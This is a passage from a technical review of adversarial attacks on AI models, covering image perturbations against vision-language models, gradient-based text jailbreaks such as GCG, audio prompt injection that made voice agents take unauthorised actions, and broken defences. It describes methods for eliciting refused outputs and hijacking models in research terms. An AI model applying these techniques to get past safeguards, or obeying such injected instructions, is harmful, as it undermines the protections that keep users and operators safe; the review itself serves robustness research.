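Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transfer attacks on VLMs are impossible, and they say a different search might do better. They suggest that an image gives the search too much freedom. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values with 256 settings each, or roughly 10^2,000,000 possibilities, while the text attacks that inspired the study chose among about 10^100. With so many possibilities, one image can exploit a separate weakness in each of eight models, and a ninth model may have none of those weaknesses. In fact, attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one. Too much freedom would also help explain why random crops matter so much in embedding attacks, since the crops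 rule out many of the fragile solutions.

### Does the choice of target explain the difference?

The two kinds of attack depend on different parts of the surrogate. Embedding matching changes the vision encoder's output. Any encoder trained on ordinary photographs has to distinguish toasters from bananas, and if Ilyas and colleagues are right that models learn fragile but useful patterns, separately trained encoders will rely on many of the same ones. Forcing particular words also involves the surrogate's projector and language model, so the perturbation can depend on how those two components represent things, which may differ in another model.

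Gupta and colleagues develop a similar idea mathematically. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal list φ(x) of H numbers and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network rotates this list and adjusts its weights to compensate, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to x affects both equally. But if an attacker adds the same perturbation d directly to each internal list, the first output changes by w · d and the second by w · (Qd), where Q is a rotation.

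For example, with w = (1, 0) and d = (0.1, 0), the first output rises by 0.1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qd is (0, 0.1), so the second output does not change. If Q is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to lower the second output as to raise it, and the average size of its effect falls to about √(2/πH) of the original, or 1.2% when H is 4,096.

Their experiments suggest that VLMs diverge at the projector. Gupta and colleagues compared the embeddings of 100 images after the projector and found that no two VLMs produced similar embeddings. When they optimised a perturbation at that point, bypassing the vision encoder and the projector, it did transfer to other models. Someone who can only submit images cannot do this, but the result is consistent with the failure to transfer to the model whose projector was trained separately.

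Under Gupta and colleagues' own definition, changing an image's pixels changes the input. Yet they class an image given to a VLM as an attack on the model's representations, because its effect on the language model resembles a change to the model's internal numbers. If images belonged in that class, they should hardly transfer between unrelated models, and the results on GPT, Gemini and Claude contradict that.

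In a more plausible version, a picture is ordinary input for the vision encoder and a change of representation only for the language model. Embedding-matching attacks would then transfer for the same reason that attacks between classifiers do, and exact-text attacks would not. The main experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* do not test this version because they include no embedding-matching attack. They also cover only VLMs with a separate projector. A 2024 study by Rando and colleagues likewise found no transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start, so a mismatch between projectors cannot be the only cause.

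Some of the evidence fits the revised account. A general subject transfers more often than a full set of keywords, and specific false answers seem even harder to transfer. Bailey and colleagues made an image that got LLaVA to write an exact sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the same group also optimised images on two VLMs together and could not get them to transfer. Those images were not meant to overcome refusals, so safety training is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

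Other results count against a sharp division. The attack by Cao and colleagues includes a term that makes the surrogate generate the target caption word by word, and this term contributed the most of the three based on the Q-Former. The resulting images also changed the descriptions given by LLaVA, which has no Q-Former and uses a different language model. A loss on particular words can therefore help an image to transfer. But the surrogate in those tests shared LLaVA's vision encoder, and the attack only had to produce a description similar to the target, not the same sentence. The strong transfer from eight closely related models also suggests that transfer is a matter of degree, and that even an exact-text attack carries over if the models are similar enough. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a later paper that claims such images do transfer between open VLMs, but they note differences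 in its set-up.

The two groups of studies differ in task as well as loss. One group tries to elicit a description, which VLMs readily give, and accepts a loose match. The other tries to elicit answers that many of the models are trained to withhold, using a single image that has to work with many different requests. None of these studies computes both kinds of perturbation from the same photographs and surrogates and tests them on the same closed models, so they cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the task.

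## Why is text harder to perturb than pixels?

An attacker could also leave the banana photograph alone and change the accompanying text, using the same loss for "This is a toaster." But in a 2023 study, leading text search methods mostly failed to find solutions that researchers knew existed, while image attacks succeeded every time. Text attacks have improved a lot since then, but they still tend to produce odd-looking text.

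### A small step or a jump

A stored photograph is also discrete, with only 256 levels for each value. But the levels are ordered and close together, so an attacker can treat them as continuous, follow the gradient and round at the end. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level.

Unlike pixel values, token numbers don't reflect similarity. Token 5,001 might be "kettle" and token 5,002 a comma. There are no intermediate values between two tokens, so an attacker can only replace one with another.

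A language model represents each token by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But the gradient describes how the loss responds to a small change in the embedding, and swapping one token for another replaces the whole embedding. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the loss is (e − 1)², and the current token is at e = 0, where the slope is −2. The table compares the change in loss that the slope predicts with the actual change.

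| Move | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Small step, from 0 to 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.059 |
| Exchange for a token at 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Exchange for a token at 4 | −8 | +8 |

The prediction is nearly perfect for the small step, but it ranks the token at 4 above the other token, even though choosing it makes the loss much worse. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers and the loss is far more irregular, so the gradient does not reliably show which exchange is best.

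### Counting the choices

The attacker also has far fewer choices with text. At ε = 8/255, an image value can move up or down by as many as 8 steps or stay where it is, which gives 17 possible levels. Measured in bits, where one bit is one yes-or-no choice, an image and a text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 compare as follows:

- Image: 150,528 × log₂ 17 ≈ 615,000 bits
- Text: 20 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 299 bits

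The image figure is slightly too high because fewer than 17 levels are available for very dark and very bright pixel values. Even so, an attacker would need about 41,000 tokens to have as many choices as with the image.

This count measures how much freedom an attacker has to change the input, not how easily a search finds a solution. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, and one of them may ask the model to say "This is a toaster.", which an attacker could write without any search. More freedom helps mainly because a gradient attack on an image adds up many tiny effects. With only 20 tokens, there are few effects to add up, so each token replacement must have a much larger effect.

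### Missing solutions that exist

When a text attack fails, the model may be resistant or the search may be too weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) separated these explanations in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* by testing attacks on problems they had already solved by brute force.

They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of it, and recorded what GPT-2, an early language model, wrote next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama", but it may write a closing bracket if the earlier text has just opened one. They chose rare outputs like this, with a probability of about one in a million, as the targets. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target, even if it wasn't the one they had found.

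ARCA, a leading attack that swaps tokens, solved 11.1% of the problems. GBDA, another leading attack, which optimises probabilities over tokens, solved 3.1%. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. Brute force had already solved every problem, so these failures are not evidence that the model resists attack.

Carlini and colleagues point out that the two methods mostly work on the easier tasks they were designed for, in which the attacker controls the text just before the output. In another of their tests, the attacker tried to make the chat model LLaMA produce offensive text. ARCA succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the user's question, but only 2% of the time when they came before it.

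PGD on images made LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 write offensive text in 100% of cases. An attempt counted as a success if the answer contained the target text anywhere.

The image and text attacks had very different results, but they aren't directly comparable because the models and targets also differed. The image attacks started from random noise and had effectively no limit on how much they could change it. The final changes were still small. Assuming an image has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1, the average distortion was equivalent to changing every value by about 0.6 brightness steps on LLaVA and 2.6 on LLaMA Adapter. But because these were changes to random noise, they don't show what an observer would notice on a photograph. The tests on problems with known solutions are better evidence than this comparison that the text searches were weak.

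Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would find prompts that make a chat model write the target text. The image attacks had shown that some embeddings do this, so some ordinary tokens might too.

### Using the gradient to make a shortlist

A method for estimating the effect of an exchange already existed. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that character's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Exchanging character a for character b subtracts 1 at place a and adds 1 at place b. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to this list, the estimated change in loss is

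g_b − g_a

The same formula works for tokens. It is the straight-line prediction from the example above, because g_b − g_a equals the difference between the two embeddings multiplied by the gradient at the current embedding. It is fast because one backward pass through the model estimates the effect of every possible single-token replacement. A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 639,980 such replacements, and measuring each one exactly would take a separate run.

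Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack was untargeted and could change up to 10% of the characters. It kept the ten most promising sets of changes at each stage. The classifier mislabeled more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed a story's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

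Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the estimate to chat models but did not rely on it to pick the winner. At each step, their greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) does the following:

1. Use the gradient to shortlist the most promising replacements for every token the attacker controls.
2. Draw a random sample of exchanges from all the shortlists.
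3. Run the model on each sampled exchange and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.

In the one-number example, both tokens might make the shortlist, but the exact check would choose the token at 1 over the token at 4. The gradient only has to be accurate enough to put some useful exchanges on the shortlist.

Zou and colleagues tried to make the chat model Vicuna write 100 exact strings of a kind that chat models normally refuse to write. GCG produced 88 of them. AutoPrompt, an older method that also combines a shortlist with exact checks, produced only 25, although it ran the model equally often per step. Unlike GCG, AutoPrompt picks one position before looking for replacements, so it presumably spends many steps on positions where no replacement helps much.

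This result came a month after Carlini and colleagues published their conjecture, and it largely confirms it. (Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers.) On harmless targets made of random tokens, which are known to be reachable, *Claudini* (2026) reports new search methods with about a tenth of the loss of the best earlier method, even after tuning. A later section covers text attacks on robots.

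### Embeddings that match no words

An attacker with the model's weights could avoid swapping tokens by optimising their embeddings directly. Each embedding is a list of continuous numbers, so gradient descent works much as it does on pixels. But the result usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens, so nobody can type it. Replacing it with the nearest token can change the embedding a lot, and the attack may stop working. An image can produce these in-between embeddings.

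Some methods try to stay closer to real tokens by optimising a probability for each token at each position. The model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. At the end, the attacker keeps only the most likely token at each position. If the weights are 0.4 for "toaster", 0.35 for "kettle" and 0.25 for "oven", the final text contains just "toaster", which is a different input from the mixture that worked. In the test on Vicuna, neither GBDA, which works this way, nor PEZ, another gradient-based method, produced an exact match.

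*GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gets better results from the same idea. In its scenario, a user copies a ready-made prompt from a website without knowing that an attacker has added text to the end. The added text has to work with whatever image the user supplies, so the search alternates between changing the text to make the target more likely and changing a training image to make the target less likely. This keeps the text from depending on one particular image.

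For position i, the method keeps a score θ_ij for every token j and computes the weights

w_ij = exp((θ_ij + G_ij)/τ) / Σₖ exp((θ_ik + G_ik)/τ)

Here G is random noise, which makes the search try slightly different mixtures, and τ is the temperature. A low temperature pushes the mixture towards a single token, so less changes when the attacker discards the others. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 and no noise, the likelier one gets a weight of 0.73 at τ = 1 and more than 0.999 at τ = 0.1.

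Zeng and colleagues tested their method on MiniGPT-4, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, with full access to each model. The targets included "Yes", "too late", "I'm sorry" and "This image is in black", and an attempt succeeded only if the model's answer matched the target. Success rates for these four targets ranged from 32% to 64%. They were lowest on LLaVA, at 32% to 36%, where the method did only slightly better than earlier ones. For "Yes" on one set of photographs, it reached 36%, compared with 33% for the best earlier method.

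The main results don't report how often the models gave the target outputs without an attack. This matters most for "Yes", which is sometimes the right answer to one of the printed questions, whether there are any bicycles in the image. "This image is in black" is a better test because a model would seldom say it unprompted, and the success rates for it were 35% to 58%. Zeng and colleagues say that because language is discrete, it is harder for text attacks to approach the near-perfect success rates of image attacks. VMA reached such rates on some prompts.

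### Images that the model turns into tokens

If text is hard to perturb because it is discrete, models that convert images into discrete tokens might resist image attacks too. These models encode an image as embeddings, then replace each embedding with the closest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. If the entries are 0, 1 and 2, an embedding of 0.40 becomes 0. Raising it to 0.45 still gives 0, but raising it to 0.51 gives 1. The slope of this replacement step is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use an ordinary gradient calculation to find which way to change the image.

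Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) studied Chameleon, an open model that represents each image as 1,024 tokens, in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. Gradients can't pass through the step that replaces image features with tokens, so they trained a small network to approximate that step smoothly and computed gradients through the network instead. One version of the network produced embeddings, and the other produced a probability for each possible token. They then optimised images, with no limit on how much the pixels could change, to make Chameleon answer 80 requests that it would normally refuse.

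With the stand-ins in place, the two versions' images succeeded on 70% and 71% of the requests. But an ordinary copy of Chameleon uses the real tokeniser, and when Rando and colleagues restored it, the first version's success rate fell to zero and the second's to 47.5%.

They conclude that images did better than text, because GCG, the text attack, succeeded on 64% of the requests. That is true only with the stand-in, since the text attack did better against the real tokeniser. They also estimate that a successful image took about a third as much computation as a successful text, but this too comes from attacks that used the stand-in.

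The success rate depended heavily on how much the attack softened the stand-in's probabilities. Without softening, almost all the probability went to one token, the gradient for the others nearly vanished, and no image worked with the real tokeniser. Moderate softening raised the rate to 47.5%, and further softening returned it to zero. The model was the same throughout, so the low rates came from poor gradients and not from a lack of damaging images. These results therefore don't show that the tokeniser gives partial protection.

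*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its attacks run the model with the real tokens but compute the gradient as if there were no replacement step. The attacks have full access to each system, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers. FuseLIP and UniTok are built on discrete image tokens, and the last row shows a VLM that uses UniTok.

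| System and task | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP, labelling Imagenette photographs | 93.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| UniTok, labelling ImageNet photographs | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VLM with UniTok, average of three question sets | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

These budgets are a half and a quarter of the usual 8/255, so discreteness alone did not protect the models from untargeted attacks. The attacker still changes pixels, and everything up to the codebook is continuous, so enough small changes can push the embeddings across the boundaries between codebook entries. With text, the attacker can only make discrete changes, and no continuous stage comes before them.

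Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that an attack can work by pushing the embeddings as far as possible from their original values just before the codebook step, without using the later parts of the model. On FuseLIP, even when the model still gave the right answer, the attack had changed about 125 of the 128 tokens on average. The exact tokens evidently matter less than how far the embeddings have moved.

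The targeted attack altered one photograph so that its embeddings matched those of another. With a perturbation of 4/255, a photograph of a train got a caption about a panda in a zoo. The paper reports that such attacks reliably changed the captions, but it gives only examples and no success rate. The evidence that an attacker can choose the output is therefore much weaker than the evidence that an attacker can cause wrong answers.

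Although text is harder to perturb than images, text attacks may transfer better to other models. When Rando and colleagues tried attacks computed on Chameleon against a version of LLaVA, the best text attack raised the success rate from 9% to 41%, while the image attacks raised it only to 10%. That would fit the suggestion by Schaeffer and colleagues that an image can be changed in so many ways that the search settles on weaknesses specific to one model.

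### What could "invisible" mean for text?

Text has no direct equivalent of a brightness limit, because readers can see any swap of one visible character for another. Researchers have to choose a different standard, and that choice largely determines how vulnerable a model appears.

HotFlip's character changes did well by one standard, which is whether people can still read the text correctly. Attacks that had to raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong topic to only 0.5 changed about 4% of the characters on average, and people's median accuracy at sorting the stories by topic fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. The classifier handled typing errors less well than people do. After one change turned "local" into "loral", its internal representation of the word was closest to those of words such as "moral" and "coral".

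A stricter standard requires the text to keep its meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the label, so a new label there is not a classifier error. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore limited a word-level attack to replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and did not let it replace common function words. Under these limits, replacing one or two words fooled a sentiment classifier on 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

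Text may also be harder to perturb because the additions are not fluent, which makes them easier to notice. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 100 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 100. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, prompts with GCG's additions had a perplexity of about 3,200 and those with GhostPrompt's about 865, compared with roughly 30 for attacks that a language model had written as ordinary sentences. GhostPrompt's printed additions are jumbles of unrelated words and fragments, which an attentive user would probably question. A filter that rejected high-perplexity text cut GhostPrompt's success rate to 13%, though diluting the jumble with more ordinary text brought the rate back up to 46%.

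The closest thing to an invisible change in text relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode gives the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it different numbers, and it includes characters that take up no space on the screen. A person may see "banana" while the model receives a different series of characters, which its tokeniser will probably split into different tokens.

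These invisible changes give the attacker fewer choices. If each of 100 letters had one look-alike, the attacker would have 100 bits to work with, a third of what 20 freely chosen tokens offer. Software can also replace look-alikes with standard letters and delete hidden characters before the model receives the text. This requires some care because Persian spelling, for example, relies on a zero-width character.

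## Does the method carry over to sound and video?

A sound file is a list of whole numbers, each recording the air pressure at one instant. Speech recognisers commonly work with 16,000 of them per second, each between −32,768 and 32,767. Ten seconds of speech therefore has 160,000 values, slightly more than the 150,528 in the banana photograph. The levels are ordered and close together, like brightness steps, so the same gradient methods apply. Since 2018, researchers with full access to a recogniser have been able to make it write sentences of their choice. They have had more trouble getting the altered sound to work when it is played in a room or given to another recogniser, and there is much less evidence for video.

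### Chosen sentences from a speech recogniser

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser. They measured the loudness of a perturbation relative to the speech in decibels (dB):

20 · log₁₀(peak of the perturbation / peak of the speech)

A perturbation 30 dB below the speech has 10^(−30/20), or about 1/32, of its peak amplitude. If the speech peaks at 8,000, the perturbation peaks at about 250.

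DeepSpeech cuts a recording into 50 frames per second and gives every letter, the space and a "blank" a probability in each frame. To get the text, it merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "tt-oo" and "t-ooo" both become "to". The loss, known as CTC, adds up all the frame sequences π that reduce to the target:

L = −log Σ_π Πᵢ P(πᵢ | frame i)

Suppose the target is "a" and there are two frames, in each of which "a" has a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.3. The sequences "aa", "a-" and "-a" have probabilities of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.18, which add up to 0.72. The search can determine which frame carries which letter, so the attacker doesn't have to specify it.

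Carlini and Wagner minimised the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of this loss, under a loudness limit that they lowered after each success. They chose ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and every attack produced exactly the chosen transcript. The perturbations were on average 31 dB quieter than the speech, with a 95% range of 15 to 45 dB. A refined loss, which ignores letters that already rank first, made them 38 dB quieter than the speech on average, but those perturbations worked reliably only with greedy decoding.

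Getting DeepSpeech to transcribe classical music as words took a louder perturbation, on average 20 dB below the music. It was easier to make it output no text for speech, which took a perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech.

A single step along the gradient could cause errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner took this as a sign that sound differs from images, where the linear account had seemed to hold. The difference may be smaller than they suggest, because in their earlier tests on photographs a single step seldom reached a chosen label either.

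### What people can hear

An equal limit on every value suits sound less well than images. A faint hiss is obvious in a pause but inaudible under a loud vowel, because a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. This effect is called masking. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used it to replace the usual limit. For each short stretch of speech, they calculated a threshold θ(k) at every frequency k, below which a listener should hear nothing extra. With p(k) for the perturbation's power at that frequency, they added this penalty to the loss:

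average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

The search first found a small perturbation that worked, then removed the usual limit and adjusted the perturbation to fall below the thresholds. The attack made Lingvo, a more modern recogniser, output the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings.

Qin and colleagues then ran online listening tests with 80 people using headphones. When people heard a single recording, 23% reported noise in the masked version, compared with 19% for untouched speech and 66% for the 2018 attack. But when they heard the masked version next to the original, they picked out the original 66% of the time, better than the 50% expected from guessing.

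### Through the air

A loudspeaker and a room change a recording before it reaches the microphone. Echoes overlap with later sounds, so each value the microphone records is a weighted sum of many earlier values from the recording. Speech stays fairly intelligible, but a finely tuned perturbation may stop working, and the 2018 attack did not work when played aloud.

Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations never produced the target sentence in simulated rooms of different sizes and echo times. The researchers then optimised new perturbations over many random rooms, so that they could not depend on one pattern of echoes. This raised the success rate to 63% in 100 unseen simulated rooms, but every listener now heard noise. Adding masking lowered the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for clean speech. The 50% seems to leave out the 19% of recordings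 on which the attack stopped working once masking was added. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings did not fully work through real loudspeakers.

*Imperio* (2019) reports success in real rooms against Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with older statistical methods. It also optimised over simulated rooms, and the attack could work without knowledge of the actual room and without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. However, a perturbation that survives being played in a room usually has to be louder, which makes it harder to hide.

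### Why chosen transcripts seldom transferred

*SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems that Hadi Abdullah co-wrote, includes a large test of whether attacks transfer between models. The researchers trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data and computed perturbations for short target phrases. None of the 17,243 recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method produced its target on another copy, nor did any of the 239,968 made with PGD. Transfer failed even between copies trained from the same random seed, which the researchers attribute to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors run the training. When the target was the recogniser's own second guess, a near-miss of the true transcript, 6.5% of attacks transferred with quieter perturbations and 40% with louder ones.

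*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes this explanation. It argues that the perturbations may have been fitted too closely to one model, and that more robust ones would transfer better. Its example is CommanderSong, an attack hidden in music, which transferred from Kaldi to the commercial recogniser iFlytek after its designers allowed for random noise. But *SoK* suggests that iFlytek may have been a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. If so, the example shows only that attacks transfer between closely related models.

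In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed one part of a recogniser at a time to find what limits transfer. With DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at zero whatever they changed, so they built a tiny recogniser for the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies of each version and counted how often a chosen output transferred.

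| Version | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Basic recogniser | 42% |
| Learned sound features instead of fixed ones | 60% |
| No recurrent layer (which carries information from frame to frame) | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a letter per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |
| Pictures of digits instead of sound | 19% |

The last row suggests that sound itself is not the obstacle, although the pictures had to be flattened into a single line of values to fit the recogniser. Most of the difficulty seems to come from needing to get a whole sequence right. If each of four numbers transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer 3% of the time, close to the measured 4%. Image attacks meant to produce an exact sentence face much the same requirement, and they have also transferred badly.

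Abdullah and colleagues expected real recognisers to remain safe from such transfer, because these recognisers need long sequences and large vocabularies to work. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) reports an exception among the many newer recognisers that learn first from unlabelled speech, for example by predicting hidden parts of it, and only then from transcripts. The researchers computed perturbations for 85 recordings on two such models and used a third to decide when to stop. The perturbations were about 30 dB quieter than the speech.

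The attack scored between 50% and 81% on six other recognisers with similar pretraining data, about 20% on two whose pretraining data differed, and under 8% on four without this kind of pretraining. The score is 1 minus the share of word errors relative to the target, so 50% means that roughly half the words were right. Olivier and colleagues suggest that this pretraining leads different models to learn overlapping features. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar explanation for why attacks transfer between image classifiers.

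### Current recognisers: mostly disruption

Recent attacks on Whisper, a widely used open speech recogniser from OpenAI, have mostly tried to spoil the transcript. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) refines a short sound that, when placed before a recording, makes Whisper stop before it writes anything. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) uses a small version of Whisper to compute altered speech, and reports that this speech causes serious errors in larger and smaller versions and in unrelated recognisers. People who transcribed the same speech got only about 5% of the words wrong.

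In an example from *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), an adversarial perturbation makes Whisper Large transcribe a ten-word sentence about a walk in a park as a passage about the Olympics, with 25 word errors. Random noise causes one error. The passage is too incoherent to look like text that anyone chose.

*TransferBreaker* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only disruption to escape automatic moderation or keyword search. Some recent work does pursue chosen outputs. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) targets chosen phrases, but still on DeepSpeech. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses altered speech or specially composed music to produce a chosen meaning instead of exact words.

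### Chosen output from audio-language models

An audio-language model works like a VLM but has an audio encoder instead of a vision encoder. Bagdasaryan and colleagues included sounds in their 2023 demonstrations, and newer studies measure how often audio attacks succeed.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder comes from Whisper. They had a speech synthesiser say the target phrase and recorded the encoder's embedding for each frame. They then searched for one perturbation that, added to any speech, would point every frame's embedding in the same direction as the target's:

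L = average over frames t of 1 − cos(Aₜ, Bₜ)

Here Aₜ is the embedding of the altered speech and Bₜ is the embedding of the target. The search used no gradients from the language model. It capped the perturbation at 2% of the largest sample value an audio file can hold. That is 34 dB below the loudest sound the file can hold, but less than 34 dB below ordinary speech, which is quieter.

The targets included the wake phrase "Hey Qwen". Average success rates ranged from 72.8% to 92.6% across three speech datasets not used in the search. An attempt counted as a success if the model's transcript matched the target exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A match shows that the model transcribed the phrase as speech, but not that it would act on it.

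These rates are far above those that Zini and colleagues got by attacking only the vision encoders of VLMs. The search ran much longer, for 30,000 steps. The target may also be easier because an encoder trained for speech recognition preserves words. A close match therefore passes the phrase almost directly to the language model.

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 models. Their attacker has the model's weights and can alter a recording, but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. As in the 2023 demonstrations, the model writes the attacker's instruction in its reply and may then follow it. To find the right alteration, they search across many possible user requests and steer the model's attention towards the audio, much as Attention Hijacking does with images. For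 models that turn sound into discrete tokens, they replace the hard choice of token with a smooth approximation.

The attack produced the chosen behaviour in 79% to 96% of cases on average, when tested on requests that the search had not used. The behaviours ranged from refusing a request to misusing a tool. Chen and colleagues also used audio made on their own computers to get commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft to take unauthorised actions. They note that some providers publish models closely related to their commercial ones, so the audio might not work on a closed model that has no closely related public model.

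They call the perturbation imperceptible because it sounds like natural room echo. This is a looser standard than masking, since a listener may hear the echo but not find it unusual. The attacker also supplies the altered audio digitally, for example in a shared file or an online meeting, so the results don't show that the attack would still work if the audio were played through a loudspeaker in a room.

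*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tests whether noise can make Qwen2-Audio produce chosen strings when the attacker has full access to the model, and counts only exact matches as successes. According to Ziv and colleagues, the noise can also work when played aloud, but gives little reliable control over the exact words. They were presenting a rival method, so their judgement needs an independent check.

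### Video: more values, less control over which ones count

A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. If each frame is the size of the banana photograph, the video has about 45 million values, so the attacker can adjust far more of them than in a single image. But neighbouring frames are nearly the same, so a different perturbation in each could show up as flicker.

Most video-language models also process only a sample of the frames. If an attacker perturbs 30 of a video's 300 frames and the model picks 8 at random, the chance that it misses all the perturbed ones is about 0.9⁸, or 43%. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) notes that models choose frames differently, so a perturbation confined to particular frames may have no effect. Perturbing every frame avoids this problem.

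A model may then average information across frames or neighbouring regions. If a value changes by 8 steps in a random direction in each of four frames, averaging them typically leaves a change of 4 steps. If the change is the same in every frame, the full 8 steps remain, although a fixed pattern may stop working as the scene moves. *VidDoS* (2026) describes sampling and averaging as filters that dilute pixel noise before it reaches the language model.

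Compression may weaken the perturbation further. Video formats typically discard fine detail, which can include a faint perturbation. Sound files have a similar problem, and Carlini and Wagner had to make their perturbations about 15 dB louder for them to survive MP3 compression.

Both video attacks aim at disruption. *CAVALRY-V* measures success by how far a model's scores fall on standard tests of video understanding, and *VidDoS* is designed to make models waste time and computation. There is no known case of a perturbed video making a video-language model write a chosen sentence, but this is only weak evidence that it can't be done. An attacker who has the model's weights and knows which frames it will process could compute gradients much as for a still image. An obvious first test would be a video that repeats one perturbed photograph.

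Like images, then, sound and video have the two things the method needs: many finely adjustable values and a usable gradient from the output back to them. But they also unfold over time. An attacker may not know which video frames a model will sample or how a room's echoes will blur the sound, so the perturbation has to work under many possible conditions. In Qin and colleagues' tests, meeting that requirement made the perturbation audible.

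## When does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

Weak search methods made language models look more robust than they were, and failed attacks on images can mislead in the same way. To show that a model is robust, a defender has to rule out every perturbation within the budget, because a single working one proves that the model is vulnerable.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, after testing nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. The defenders claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with white-box access, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes a model look robust by making its gradients useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits that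 the defenders had set.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier receives the image. Values of 117, 118 and 119 all become 112, so the gradient is zero, as it was for image tokens, and PGD has no direction to follow. But if the attacker raises a value from 119 to 121, it rounds to 128 instead of 112, so a change of 2 in the photograph becomes a change of 16 in the classifier's input. The rounding defeats the usual search but does not remove the damaging perturbations.

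Randomness can also mask gradients, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. So can a very long calculation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control on its way back to the pixels. Athalye and colleagues used these remedies:

- If a step has no usable slope, compute the gradient as if the step were not there, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues later did with image tokenisers. Rounding leaves an image roughly unchanged, so the direction is good enough when the attacker takes many steps.
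- If the defence is random, average the gradient over many draws.
- If the calculation is too long, replace it with a simpler approximation when computing the gradient, or search over a different set of variables.

One of the nine defences enlarged each image by a random amount and padded its edges. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the random sizes reduced accuracy to zero and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Another defence, thermometer encoding, turned each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 50% to zero at a budget of about 8/255.

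An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of a particular defence, and Athalye and colleagues consider it necessary to attempt one when proposing any defence. Many defences proposed later still failed against adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) mentions a re-evaluation that broke all thirteen defences it examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking twelve defences, fully or substantially.

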